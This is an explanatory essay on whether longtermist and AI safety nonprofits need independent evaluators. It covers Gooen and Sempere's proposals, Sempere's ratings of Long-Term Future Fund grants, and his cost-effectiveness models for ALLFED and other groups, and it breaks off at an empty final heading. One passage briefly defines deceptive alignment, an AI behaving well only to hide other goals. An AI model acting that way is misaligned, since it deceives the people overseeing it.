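# The case for independent evaluators of longtermist and AI safety organizations

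## Why do Gooen and Sempere think these organizations need independent evaluators?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. Many of its members are longtermists, who think that improving the long-run future, for example by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. A network of nonprofits has grown up around that view. Some research AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Others train people for that work or study dangers such as engineered pandemics.

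Ozzie Gooen and Nuño Sempere have argued since 2021 that hardly anyone publicly assesses longtermist and AI safety nonprofits, and that somebody should. They want independent evaluators, meaning people or organizations that are not part of the groups they assess or of those groups' main funders. Gooen leads the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI). The nonprofit writes research and makes software to advance forecasting, according to the Foresight Institute's profile page, *Ozzie Gooen*. Sempere did QURI's trial evaluations. In 2021 he evaluated past grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that makes mostly small grants for AI safety and other work on the long-term future, and then a number of longtermist organizations.

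The usual model for an independent evaluator is GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. GiveWell estimates how much good a donation to a given charity does, mostly in global health, publishes its estimates and reasoning, and recommends the charities that do best. A donor who knows nothing about malaria can look up an estimate of what it costs to save a life with bed nets. Donors to work on the long-term future have no comparable source. Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, set out to see how useful GiveWell's format would be for that work. Eevee (2023), in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, complained that EA's own funds make grants directly and in effect tell donors "just trust us".

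Evaluating an organization here means assessing what a nonprofit or a grant achieved. This differs from testing a model, which measures how an AI system behaves, and from frontier AI auditing, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define in *Frontier AI Auditing* as verifying the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most advanced systems.

When GiveWell started, Gooen points out, its staff were not friends with the leaders of the charities they were judging, an advantage that a longtermist version would lack. GiveWell also concentrates on the very best charities, which makes it easier to get their cooperation. It has not really tried the harder task of evaluating mediocre ones, and Gooen knows of little systematic EA research into them. GiveWell's independence has also become debatable. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the EA movement, announced a $1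 billion gift to GiveWell in July 2026, and *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* describes the two as "not independent".

### From a few funders to hidden reputations

Gooen's argument starts with money. Most of what Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) gives away comes from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts its giving so far at $7 billion across all causes. For AI safety alone, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to funders, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million in 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, the next on its list. It puts the historical giving of the much smaller LTFF at around $6 million a year, in grants of $5,000 to $200,000, handled by part-timers whose hours add up to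 roughly one full-time job.

In 2023, Gooen worried that there were only a few EA funders, that their opinions seemed highly correlated, and that this might last another 20 to 50 years. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings in which organizations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors and a small fund of his own, and tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

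That forecast already looks shaky on the amounts. For 2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects $1 billion from Coefficient, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. Coefficient would then be about three times the size of the next funder, down from nearly seven times a year earlier. But the amounts matter less here than how similar the funders' opinions are, because if five funders think alike and talk to each other, a critic who has annoyed one of them is not much better off than before.

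People who understand longtermist work well enough to assess it tend to know the people who do it, and Gooen himself goes to the same conferences as they do. The closest thing to public evaluation was a yearly review of AI safety research by a pseudonymous writer, Larks. Gooen thought it was strong but noticed that it mostly highlighted good work. One experienced critic of the movement replied to Gooen that the problem of judging people one knows should be worse in longtermism than in global health. Critics of a health program can argue about the evidence, whereas critics of a longtermist project usually end up arguing about somebody's ideas and how well they run things, which is harder to keep impersonal.

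Critics also fear the funders themselves. Gooen wrote that upsetting one can feel like "a lifetime ban" from the movement's senior jobs. Funders made him very nervous even though he had done some grantmaking, knew many of them personally and respected most of them. He compares the critic to an employee wondering whether an honest complaint is worth, say, a 3 percent chance of the boss's resentment. The employee gains little by speaking and may never learn whether the boss resented it, because a resentful boss can say nothing and act on the grudge later. If that is right, the critics who do speak up are not representative. Gooen suspects that they are mainly people with little to lose, who for the same reason tend to know less about what goes on inside.

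Gooen had also very rarely seen a funder say anything bad about an organization in public. Funders just decline to fund it, which conveys very little, so rejected applicants have to guess why. Gooen had heard guesses that funders dislike people who don't go to the right parties, or that they punish critics. But Gooen, who was a guest manager at the LTFF for a few months in 2021, expected that a fund with a policy of publicly explaining its rejections would get fewer applicants and a lot of anger. The LTFF already drew complaints for its fairly candid notes on projects it *did* fund.

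As a result, only insiders know the organizations' reputations. Gooen made this point most directly in a LessWrong discussion of Leverage Research, a small research organization with early ties to the movement, which he thought someone should have investigated in depth years before. He argued that an organization of almost any quality can look exciting to newcomers and recruit them. Some, he said, had poor reputations among people "in the know", generally for producing poor work, but nothing public reflected this. He suggested public ratings as one remedy, along with investigations that went beyond what insiders knew. Another participant argued that being "silently blackballed" is also bad for anyone honestly trying to build something good, and that the little insiders had said openly about the EA Hotel, a residence for people working on EA projects, had helped the hotel as well as everyone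 else.

The same gap can exist at the top. Before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its Future Fund was giving large sums to longtermist projects. Gooen had assumed that the movement's leaders had vetted FTX. As far as he could later tell, nobody had been responsible for doing so. Open Philanthropy had kept its distance, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, the obvious alternative, was taking FTX money. This is a good example of why somebody should have the job, but a weaker one for the quantitative evaluation that QURI favors, since Gooen doubts that any amount of better forecasting would have caught FTX when almost no one had a reason to look.

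### What Gooen proposed in 2021

In June 2021, in a discussion of Sempere's review of organizations, Gooen said that in the longer run he wanted evaluations to be done outside the large organizations, because he thought this would make the work less biased and more isolated. He thought public evaluations might become a standard kind of blog post that many people write, or one or two small organizations might be dedicated to them. He did not want QURI to do most of the evaluating.

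He listed the questions that interested him most:

- How much total impact is an organization having, positive or negative?
- How could it do better?
- How efficiently does it use money and talent?
- How valuable is its work for other people to read or engage with? (Here Gooen's comparison was with reviews on Yelp or Amazon.)

Only the first of these questions is close to what GiveWell does, and someone with no view on the probability of human extinction could answer the last. Gooen conceded that thorough evaluations for every possible use would take an impossible amount of work. He hoped that an evaluation done for one purpose, such as a funding decision, would also be useful to someone choosing a job.

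That hope matters because Gooen was less interested in funding decisions of under $1 million than in where talented people and large sums go. An evaluation might find that one small nonprofit's work is much more valuable than anyone expected, and future donors might then spend $200 million on related work, which is more than thirty years of LTFF grants at the historical rate. Founders might also learn from the evaluations what had worked and start better organizations. But these benefits are indirect and slow, so an evaluator would find it hard to show that it had caused any of them.

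### The criminal justice review

Sempere had already been reluctant to publish some of his own evaluations. *Measure is unceasing* (Sempere, 2021) lists five options for his evaluations of LTFF grantees, from publishing everything to publishing only a summary. He chose to publish the summary and just two individual cases because that "seemed the least risky". His evaluations were speculative, and a mistake could hurt someone who had made a reasonable bet and lost. He thought it was generally fair to evaluate public figures and organizations publicly.

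A year later, Sempere picked the most intimidating organization available, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (Sempere, 2022) examined about $200 million of grants that the funder made between 2013 and 2021. The review tested whether someone in the movement could publicly tell its main funder that it had got something wrong. It did not test longtermist evaluation, because the grants were part of the funder's global health and development portfolio.

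The review centers on a small model of the cost of gaining a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), roughly a year of life in good health, through US prison reform. Sempere multiplied together the number of prisoners (1.5 to 2.5 million), the share whom reform would free (25 to 75 percent), the harm of a year in prison (0.2 to 6 QALYs), the number of years sooner that reform would happen because of the money (5 to 50), the chance of success (1 to 10 percent) and a discount for other contributors. He then divided a cost of $2 billion to $20 billion by the result, which gave $1,300 to $290,000 per QALY. A similar sketch for the Against Malaria Foundation, one of GiveWell's recommended charities, gave $90 to $800. Both ranges are very wide, but because they don't overlap, Sempere concluded that the Against Malaria Foundation was the better use of money.

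Commenters soon noticed that Sempere had calculated his average of $76,000 per QALY incorrectly. He had averaged the ratio of cost to benefit, which lets a few scenarios with almost no benefit dominate the figure. Dividing average cost by average benefit gives $8,160. He added the correction, which did not change the ranking. Another writer objected to using QALYs, arguing that Open Philanthropy was trying to build a movement that would make later reforms cost-effective, and that counting QALYs misses this.

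Sempere found the timing of the grants more damaging. Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that GiveWell's top charities were getting harder to beat, and about half of the $200 million came after that. Open Philanthropy's reply explained part of the pattern. It said that it records multi-year grants in full in the year it publishes them, so an apparent surge in 2019 reflected commitments for later years. It also said the program's budget had been steady at about $25 million a year from 2017 through 2021, apart from the money that launched it as a separate organization. It defended that money as part of a managed exit, which helps grantees and future staff trust that a funder won't leave abruptly. Sempere still wanted to know why Open Philanthropy hadn't front-loaded earlier grants to the same degree. As an outsider working from a public database, he had misread part of the pattern, but Open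 Philanthropy explained it publicly only because he had published his criticism.

Getting the tone right also took work. Sempere said the piece dwelt on the negatives, acknowledged that it might seem impolite, and twice called Open Philanthropy one of the best organizations in philanthropy. He thanked a dozen people by name for comments, and Open Philanthropy's staff read the piece before publication. Gooen recalled several rounds of revision, mostly to balance politeness and information, and was sure the piece would have been far less productive without them. Even then, he worried that people with grudges would use it as ammunition, and he said publicly that it had not much changed his own high opinion of the funder. Few volunteers will do all this for one blog post, which is a decent argument for paying someone to do it.

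The funder responded well. One of its staff had seen an earlier, blunter draft and recommended publishing, which surprised Gooen. In its public reply, the funder welcomed the criticism and said it hoped for more. Nothing in the episode looks like retaliation, but the kind Gooen fears would be invisible, so his fear is very hard to disprove. Sempere was uneasy about incentives. He wrote that if someone had realized in 2017 that the program was a poor bet, it might have been difficult to tell Open Philanthropy in a way it would have found useful, and he was not sure that anyone had a reason to try.

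### How good is the evidence that people hold back?

Gooen acknowledges that his evidence is not very good. His 2023 essays rest mostly on anecdote, introspection and management books. When an early reviewer told him that discomfort wasn't a problem at all, he chose not to argue because he wanted to explore what the problem looked like rather than prove that it was severe.

Some testimony points the other way. A blogger who criticizes effective altruism reported being regularly invited to speak at the movement's events and having many effective altruist readers who engaged with even the densest posts. In this critic's experience, few communities took criticism so well. But the critic also admitted to having been frightened at times, with billions of dollars and people's life work at stake. This experience is also probably a poor guide to whether ordinary grantees feel free to speak, since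 the movement invites this critic to its events because of the criticism.

The other experienced critic replied in roughly that way, and thought that powerful people don't notice when others keep quiet around them. They hear objections from colleagues who mostly agree with them, and conclude that everyone feels free to object. This critic had spoken to many people who did not find longtermism very plausible and had decided, rationally, that saying so was not smart. The explanation is plausible, but it fits almost any observation, since both open argument and its absence count in its favor.

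One commenter agreed that people withhold public criticism but disputed the reason. He or she argued that managers don't criticize employees in public mainly because they have easier ways to get what they want, not because it is awkward. Gooen answered that many managers can't just fire the people they have complaints about. This disagreement hardly affects the case for evaluators, because donors learn equally little whether a funder keeps quiet out of embarrassment or because rejection is easier.

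One commenter raised an objection that does threaten the case. The commenter thought AI safety researchers mostly ignore criticism, and cited a recent series of critical posts on deceptive alignment, the worry that an AI system might behave well only to hide other goals. A well-qualified data scientist wrote the posts, but they drew only one or two thoughtful comments. The commenter argued that people in global health seek out external review, while people who expect dangerous AI within a few years feel they have no time for it. If so, even a fully independent and fearless evaluator could change nothing. Gooen agreed that discomfort is only one of many things that can stop a good critique from changing a decision.

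The movement has run several contests with cash prizes for criticism, but insiders judged them, so one commenter saw them as a way to create a controlled opposition. Gooen thought the main contest was worthwhile, but many of the winning entries seemed to him like ordinary research, and the uncomfortable subjects still went mostly unaddressed.

A survey could settle some of this. Gooen proposed asking groups on the edges of the movement whom they feel able to criticize, instead of asking those at the center whether they feel open to feedback. He started with a few polls of his Twitter followers, which he called incredibly hasty and "obviously very biased".

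## What did Sempere find about the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees?

Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, published in June 2021, is a retrospective evaluation, which assesses what a grant or project achieved after the fact. Sempere rated 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He judged that eleven had gone at least as well as expected and six had gone worse. He could find very little about the other six.

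Gooen had suggested the project, and these grants looked like a good place to start because the fund had a fairly high bar, each grant had a clear amount and purpose, and the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Earlier rounds had gone mostly to established organizations, with little explanation. The managers behind these two rounds backed more speculative work and explained more of their reasoning, and some readers harshly criticized their choices. The grants funded work such as a summer school on AI safety, a summit on biological risks and several people's independent research. Commenters pointed out that the fund was already rather different by 2021, so Sempere was unsure how far his results would generalize.

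For each grantee, Sempere briefly searched Google and two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, aiming for "80% of value in 20% of the time". He contacted few people, partly to save effort and partly because he and Gooen wanted to know how much an outsider could find out without help. He had the fund's published reasons for each grant but not the applications.

### Gooen's own grants

Gooen, who suggested evaluating these grants, had received $90,000 across the two rounds. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) payout report lists $20,000 for him to build an online forecasting community, and its *April 2019* (2019) report lists another $70,000 for forecasting infrastructure. In the second application, he wrote that he hoped to set up evaluations of many projects, including his own.

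Sempere left five grants worth $195,000 out of his totals because of a perceived conflict of interest. He didn't list them, but Gooen's two were presumably among them. This avoided the most obvious problem, which was grading the person he worked with, but it didn't make him fully independent of the fund, because Gooen had been its grantee and was a guest manager there in the same year. Readers could not check whether Sempere rated the LTFF too generously, because he kept nearly all the individual ratings private.

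The fund's managers had similar trouble. One disclosed in the April report that he lived in the same group house as a grantee he was recommending.

### The success rate

Sempere sorted the 23 grants into five groups:

| Result | Money | Share of money | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| Met expectations | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
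| Fell short of hopes | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Failed | $110,000 | 14% | 3 | 13% |
| Too little found to judge | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| All grants | $803,650 | 100% | 23 | 100% |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30 to 40 percent but did not explain how he calculated it. Counting only the grants that beat expectations gives 26 percent. Adding those that met expectations gives 48 percent, or 41 percent by dollars. Leaving out the six grants he could learn little about makes it 11 of 17, or 65 percent. The only simple calculation that falls within his range leaves out those six and counts only the grants that beat expectations, which gives 6 of 17, or 35 percent. That would be a strange definition of success, because a grant that did exactly what the fund expected would count as a failure.

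The unknowns make up a larger share of the money than of the grants, probably because they include the largest grant in either round, $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. That grant is too big for the second, third and fourth rows of the table. It doesn't fit in the first row either, because that row includes a $39,000 grant to a video maker, or among the five excluded grants if those include Gooen's two. If it is one of the unknowns, as seems likely, just over half of the money in that category went to a well-known organization that Sempere could have emailed.

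One reader asked Sempere whose expectations he meant. He answered that he would ideally have measured something like good done per dollar, but this was impractical across such different projects. Instead, he had asked whether each grant achieved the fund's stated purpose, or something about as valuable if plans had changed. The fund hadn't always stated a purpose that anyone could score. For three $30,000 research grants, the Long-Term Future Fund manager who recommended them wrote mainly that the research directions were promising and that he learned a lot from talking to the applicants. He left it to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, to judge the quality of the work.

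Another reader wanted a comparison with other funders, since a success rate means little on its own. Sempere didn't have one, but he noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. Individuals did better than organizations, though there were few organizations. People who got money for conferences and workshops generally delivered them. Researchers with less definite plans did worse, but Sempere warned that he might be calling plans vague because they had failed.

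A collaborator who had read all the ratings found few surprises in them and thought a regular reader of the two forums could have guessed most of the results. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes evaluation will overturn insiders' opinions. Outsiders, who don't already have those opinions, had more to learn from the ratings but never saw them.

### When a search finds nothing

Sempere was at first inclined to count a grant as a failure if he found no information about its results. Then he followed up on some of the grants, and it seemed that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

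He still thought that silence should count for something, and explained why in a discussion with a commenter. A project can succeed or fail, and in either case it may or may not leave something for a searcher to find. People usually write about their successes and keep quiet about their failures, so a project that left nothing is more likely to have failed. Here are some invented numbers for 100 grants, half of which succeed:

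| | Search finds something | Search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 40 | 10 |
| Failed | 10 | 40 |

Before the search, a given grant has a 50 percent chance of having succeeded. If the search finds nothing, the grant is one of the 50 in the right-hand column. Only 10 of those succeeded, so the chance drops to 20 percent.

The size of the drop depends on the field. Sempere thought that independent research on foundational topics could leave much less to find than a conference does. To use invented numbers again, if only 20 of the 50 successes and 5 of the 50 failures left a trace, then 30 of the 75 grants that left none would have succeeded, and their chance of success would fall only to 40 percent.

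The success rate is 48 percent if all six unknown grants failed, and 65 percent if they succeeded as often as the rest. Both figures are probably wrong. The invented rates above would imply one or two successes among the six, for an overall rate of 53 to 58 percent.

The commenter accepted the logic but objected to publishing the conclusion. If a grantee promised a book and no book appeared, the project most likely went badly, but the author may have fallen ill. The commenter would have written only that the outcome was unclear. They would have been readier to judge a whole round, because seven grants out of ten without visible results can't all be bad luck. Sempere saw a conflict between keeping the peace and telling readers as much as possible. He also saw a drawback to holding silence against grantees, since it might push them toward work with visible results.

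### The two published cases

Robert Miles makes videos explaining AI safety. The fund gave him $39,000 in April 2019, when his channel's videos averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000, or 963,000 in all. Sempere assumed one grant a year and calculated a cost of 7 cents per view, though two grants of $39,000 would make it about 8 cents. The second grant was actually $60,000, according to *long term future fund september 2020 grants* (2020), so the fund gave $99,000 in total, or about 10 cents per view. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on the crowdfunding site Patreon, and including two years of that income raises the figure to 13 cents. Sempere had allowed for other income and thought even 30 cents would be cheap, so these corrections don't change his conclusion.

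Video views aren't worth much in themselves, though. The fund liked Miles's channel because he was trying to interest future researchers rather than get the largest audience. Sempere admitted he didn't know how many viewers went on to do research, but still rated the grant more successful than expected.

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) came a little closer to measuring the result the fund hoped for. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety video makers. All of them named Miles first, and three people told him that they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. Abramovitch and Austin estimated that the channel had cost about $1 million over ten years, including about $300,000 from the LTFF. People had watched it for 31.6 million minutes, at a cost of about 3 cents a minute. The three careers, reported in an informal survey, are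 still the only evidence of the result the fund hoped for.

The other case was Kocherga, a Moscow hub for effective altruists and people interested in rationality. Its main organizer, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, got $50,000. As a non-Russian, Sempere found the hub hard to judge, so he wrote to Matyuhin. Matyuhin answered that the grant had kept the hub going until 2020. He said it had since become financially independent and moved online, with 8 to 12 events and 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

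That rating is reasonable if the grant was meant to keep Kocherga open. Before the grant, Kocherga's organizers wrote in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* that they held 40 to 50 events a month, and they appealed for money to keep running. In 2021 the hub held eight to 12 a week, or about 35 to 52 a month, so it was roughly as busy as before. But Matyuhin had also proposed to hire two people, improve the hub's workshops and develop a model for local communities elsewhere, and the Long-Term Future Fund hoped for a stronger connection between Russian talent and the rest of the world. Sempere reported no results on these goals. If the fund expected the hub to grow, his rating was generous.

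### Was the fund too cautious?

Sempere found the overall results "intuitively disappointing". He added that the LTFF might nonetheless have been taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects and expecting a few large successes to make up for the failures. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates this with a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths, which is as good as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. In 2016 the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, was open to supporting work more than 90 percent likely to fail.

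One commenter's first reaction was the opposite of Sempere's. So many grants had gone well that the commenter thought the fund must be taking too little risk. This could be right if, for example, the fund can choose between safe grants, which always produce 1 unit of value, and risky grants, which produce 100 units one time in 20 and otherwise nothing. (These numbers are invented too.) Only 5 percent of the risky grants would succeed, but they would produce 5 units on average, so a low success rate would be a good sign.

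Sempere doubted that real projects succeed or fail like lottery tickets. He expected a research group such as GovAI, which works on AI governance, to produce results of many sizes, including a few very large ones. Repeated failures would also lower his estimate of its chance of a big success.

The commenter agreed about GovAI but still worried that a fund could miss the outliers by picking projects that look safe. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, 890 are worth 1, 100 are worth 3, and ten are worth 1,000. A fund that always picked the 3s would do three times as well as one that picked typical applicants, but a lottery would do better still, with an average of about 11. The commenter thought it implausible that the LTFF was worse than a lottery, and eventually decided that their first reaction had probably been a mistake.

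Another reader thought the results showed good calibration. Excluding the unknowns, six grants did better than expected, five did about as expected and six did worse, as one would see if the managers were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. This reading is reasonable if "expected" means the typical result. If it means the average, an even split is odd for a hits-based funder, because most of its grants should do worse than the average, as 19 out of 20 tickets do in the invented lottery.

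Sempere's groups can't settle the argument because they don't show how much good each grant did. If the fund expects 10 units of good from a grant and gets 20, the grant counts as more successful than expected. If it expects 10,000 and gets 5,000, the grant counts as a disappointment, although it did 250 times as much good as the first. One commenter noted that a single grant could have produced 99 percent of all the value, and that this grant could even be one that fell short of the fund's hopes.

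Another commenter wanted an extra group for extreme successes and suggested that Roam, a note-taking software company, might belong in it. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report shows that it made the Roam grant a few months after the rounds Sempere studied. Sempere agreed that ignoring total value was among the things he liked least about his work. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) had offered $1,500 for a study of that question, which Sempere's ratings don't answer.

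### Whether to publish the ratings

Sempere had written up the grants one by one in a private document. He showed it to some of the LTFF's managers, and a few found it at least somewhat useful. The head of EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, also welcomed the public version and floated the idea of paying for more. Sempere put his five options for publishing to EA Forum readers:

1. Publish every evaluation, including the negative ones.
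2. Publish the summary and all the evaluations except the most embarrassing.
3. Publish the summary and only the positive evaluations.
4. Publish the summary and two evaluations, one of a fairly public figure and one of somebody who had given permission.
5. Publish only the summary.

Sempere had chosen the fourth. He had rated both Miles and Matyuhin as successes, so readers never saw an example of what he counted as a failure.

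He worried most about researchers who had nothing to show for their grant. They might already feel bad, and a public verdict could make others treat them worse. One reader feared that people would stop applying for grants if strangers would grade them afterward, especially grants from a fund like the LTFF, whose failed bets can look like waste to an outsider. Another said that it is worse to be the only person in a critical post than to be one of 20, so publishing a full set of evaluations might hurt each grantee less than publishing a selection.

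Readers also suggested compromises. If a grantee vetoed publication, Sempere could report only whether the evaluation was positive or negative. That would keep the totals accurate, although people could guess that most of those who refused had done badly. Leaving out names would help less, because the fund publishes a description and an amount for every grant, and details such as "$39,000 to make videos" make a grantee easy to identify. One 2019 grantee volunteered to have their evaluation published.

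Sempere also wondered whether to let the people he evaluated respond before publication. An experienced reviewer recommended sending them a draft, because organizations care about small details that a reviewer is happy to fix, and if they aren't asked, they will complain later and damage the review's credibility. This reviewer didn't feel obliged to print their replies. Someone else objected that such damage can be deserved, because a few small mistakes give readers reason to suspect larger ones. Sempere agreed, and thought he might even want readers to judge his error rate that way.

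Sending a draft to the people being evaluated doesn't always prevent a dispute. Abramovitch and Austin contacted the video makers they were rating, and one of them, Michaël Trazzi, replied that the draft had missed important data and suggested a delay, but they published anyway. Trazzi then posted corrections that raised his score from 18 to 389 quality-weighted minutes of viewing per dollar. Abramovitch said he was happy to correct the data but stood by his estimate of Trazzi's costs.

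## Can the impact of longtermist organizations be measured well enough to compare them?

When Sempere started evaluating longtermist organizations in 2021, he expected results like GiveWell's, but many orders of magnitude more uncertain. For example, one organization might do between 1 and 1,000,000 units of good with a given amount of money, and another between 0.01 and 1,000, so a donor would still know which to prefer. He didn't produce estimates like these for any of the organizations. He published a list of questions about each one, some tentative answers, and 27 of his own forecasts, which he entered into Foretold, QURI's forecasting software.

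The review covered nine organizations, plus three in an appendix whose evaluations he trusted less. He mostly left out the AI alignment groups that Larks already reviewed. To keep the job manageable, he also left out funders, such as the LTFF and Open Philanthropy, and he postponed reviewing QURI itself until the end of the year. He was least sure about omitting the Center for Election Science, which works on better voting systems. He skipped it partly because its route to impact was too clear, whereas most of the others had an "impenetrable fog" in theirs. He hadn't recorded his hours but guessed that the review took two weeks to a month of part-time work, or less than two working days per organization.

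Sempere warned readers not to use the results for real decisions and told them about the errors in his past evaluations. By his own count, his evaluation of LTFF grantees had two significant mistakes and about six minor ones across 24 grants (the evaluation itself lists 23). His evaluation of ten prize-winning EA Forum posts had significant errors in at least three, and both counts include only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

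### ALLFED's 95 percent

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) researches how to feed people after a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war whose smoke blocks the sun for years. Its fundraising appeal, *Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) Progress Report*, put the cost of saving a life in the present generation at $0.20 to $400. It also argued that spending $100 million on foods for such catastrophes would probably do more for the far future than spending the same amount on AI safety.

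ALLFED had a numerical model behind the comparison with AI, so Sempere could replace its inputs with his own. The model combines the chance of a full-scale nuclear war, or of another catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, with the amount of harm that preparation would prevent. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), had made a version too. The three sets of inputs gave these probabilities that money for food research beats money for AI risk:

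| Inputs | Next dollar | After about $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| ALLFED | 95% | 60% |
| Sandberg | 100% | 80% |
| Sempere | 50% | 15% |

Sempere stood by his 50 percent estimate but thought his 15 percent was too low. The gap made him distrust ALLFED's 95 percent. Still, he thought even odds were pretty good, and that the case for this kind of work was more robust than he might have expected. But the percentages don't show how much better either option is. Suppose food research has an even chance of being the better option, and is 100 times better when it is, while an AI project is only twice as good when it comes out ahead. A donor should then choose food research.

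ALLFED's director, David Denkenberger, replied within two days. One input, 3 to 50 percent, was a share of the harm from a nuclear war, but Sempere had read it as a share of humanity's whole future and so found it far too high. In Denkenberger's example, a war has a 10 percent chance of happening in the next 30 years and would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 10 percent, and preparation would prevent half of that loss. The benefit is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or half a percentage point of humanity's potential. Sempere accepted this and raised his own figure for the input from 0–5 percent to 0–15 percent. He changed the model but not the post, so the published 50 percent predates the correction.

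They also had different plans in mind. Sempere had assumed that preparation would cost $50 million to $50 billion and that some factories would already be running. ALLFED wanted to spend $30 million to $200 million on research and planning, and expected countries to convert their paper mills after the disaster. Sempere guessed that ALLFED's plan would help two to ten times less, because institutions ignore or forget plans. But it would also cost about 20 times less, judging by the geometric midpoints of the two ranges. So by his own figures, ALLFED's plan would be two to ten times more cost-effective than the one he had modeled, though he didn't publish a new probability.

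Sempere still found ALLFED's numbers high. He doubted that someone with $100 million in 1980, knowing only that a pandemic would come within a century, could have reduced the harm from COVID-19 by even 10 percent. Denkenberger answered that governments had already spent billions preparing for pandemics, but he could find no preparations for feeding people through a disaster lasting several years. He argued that the first money spent on a problem usually achieves the most.

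None of this settled whether ALLFED did good work. Some of Sempere's colleagues thought it didn't, and he wanted independent experts to judge. He also reported that ALLFED hadn't answered his questions about its staff and budget. Denkenberger couldn't find any such questions, and Sempere concluded that he had probably confused ALLFED's web address with a similar one. ALLFED would probably have caught both this mistake and the misread input if Sempere had sent it a draft.

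### Head counts and borrowed opinions

Sempere had no model to work from when he assessed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research center at Cambridge. After a colleague said something "weird" was going on there, Sempere skimmed the researchers' past work and sorted the researchers by whether they worked on what he considered valuable. He counted about 5 who did, 4 he was unsure of, and 14 he classed as "unaligned or unproductive". People who commented on the assessment called it "almost unfairly subjective".

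Denkenberger could point to the input that Sempere had misread, but CSER couldn't identify a similar error, because the count depended on Sempere's values and he didn't publish the list. Sempere later said he should probably have averaged his impression with that of CSER's leaders, who knew more and presumably thought their work worthwhile. A reader pointed out that this applied to every organization in the review. Sempere agreed, but said it had stood out here because his verdict was so negative. He liked the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which promotes the interests of future people in the UK Parliament, but his verdict on CSER made him hesitant about the group's closeness to it.

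In several other cases Sempere relied on somebody else's opinion:

- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology is a Washington think tank whose research he found lucid. He couldn't tell whether it affected policy, so he leaned on Open Philanthropy's willingness to give it $55 million and then another $8 million.
- 80,000 Hours gives career advice, and he deferred heavily to its review of itself. That review mostly counted changes in people's career plans, which 80,000 Hours thought were only a minority of its value.
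- He considered FHI too large to evaluate quickly and used its reputation as a delayed sign of its quality.

This is understandable for less than two days' work, but it defeats much of the purpose, because an evaluator who defers to Open Philanthropy's judgment doesn't give donors a check on that judgment.

Insiders corrected him on some facts. He had the impression that the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, was rather disconnected from other longtermist groups, but a former fellow listed half a dozen people who had moved between it and those groups. Someone who worked with FHI's biosecurity team said the team was larger than its web page showed.

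Sempere came closest to a real measurement with LessWrong. He assumed that every 100 votes on posts represented two weeks of a researcher's work. Users cast about 40,000 votes on posts in 2020, which would represent 800 weeks, or roughly 15 years, of research. Sempere got 17 years because he counted four weeks to a month. LessWrong had about six staff, so it seemed to produce far more research than they could have done themselves. But the figure of two weeks per 100 votes was a rough guess, and he didn't know how many of the posts people would have written elsewhere.

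### The five-step proposal

The following February, Sempere (2022), in *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions*, proposed a way to get from crude measures like this one to comparisons between very different projects:

1. Create narrow units, each for one kind of work, such as a measure of research quality.
2. Evaluate projects in those units.
3. Create more general units, such as the reduction in the risk of human extinction, and factors for converting the narrow units into them.
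4. Resolve or quantify the crucial considerations, which are questions whose answers could overturn a ranking. How much do animals matter compared with people? How heavily should one discount the future?
5. Do more evaluations, and do them better and more cheaply.

GiveWell already does the first three steps for global health. It estimates how many deaths a malaria program prevents, and it values saving a child under five as much as doubling 117 people's consumption for a year. Sempere wanted to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in this way. People who disagree with the 117 figure can still use the estimate of deaths prevented and apply their own conversion. The first two steps are useful even if the rest fail, because a funder choosing between two research groups may never need to compare either with a malaria charity.

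He thought the estimates only had to be better than what people would otherwise use, which was often status, connections or expert opinion. He admitted the ranges would get wider with each conversion. But he expected that after careful study, people would usually be 70 to 85 percent confident about which of two projects was better, and less often near 50 percent. His own attempt with ALLFED had left him at 50 percent, though he had not studied it for long.

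### Do the units work?

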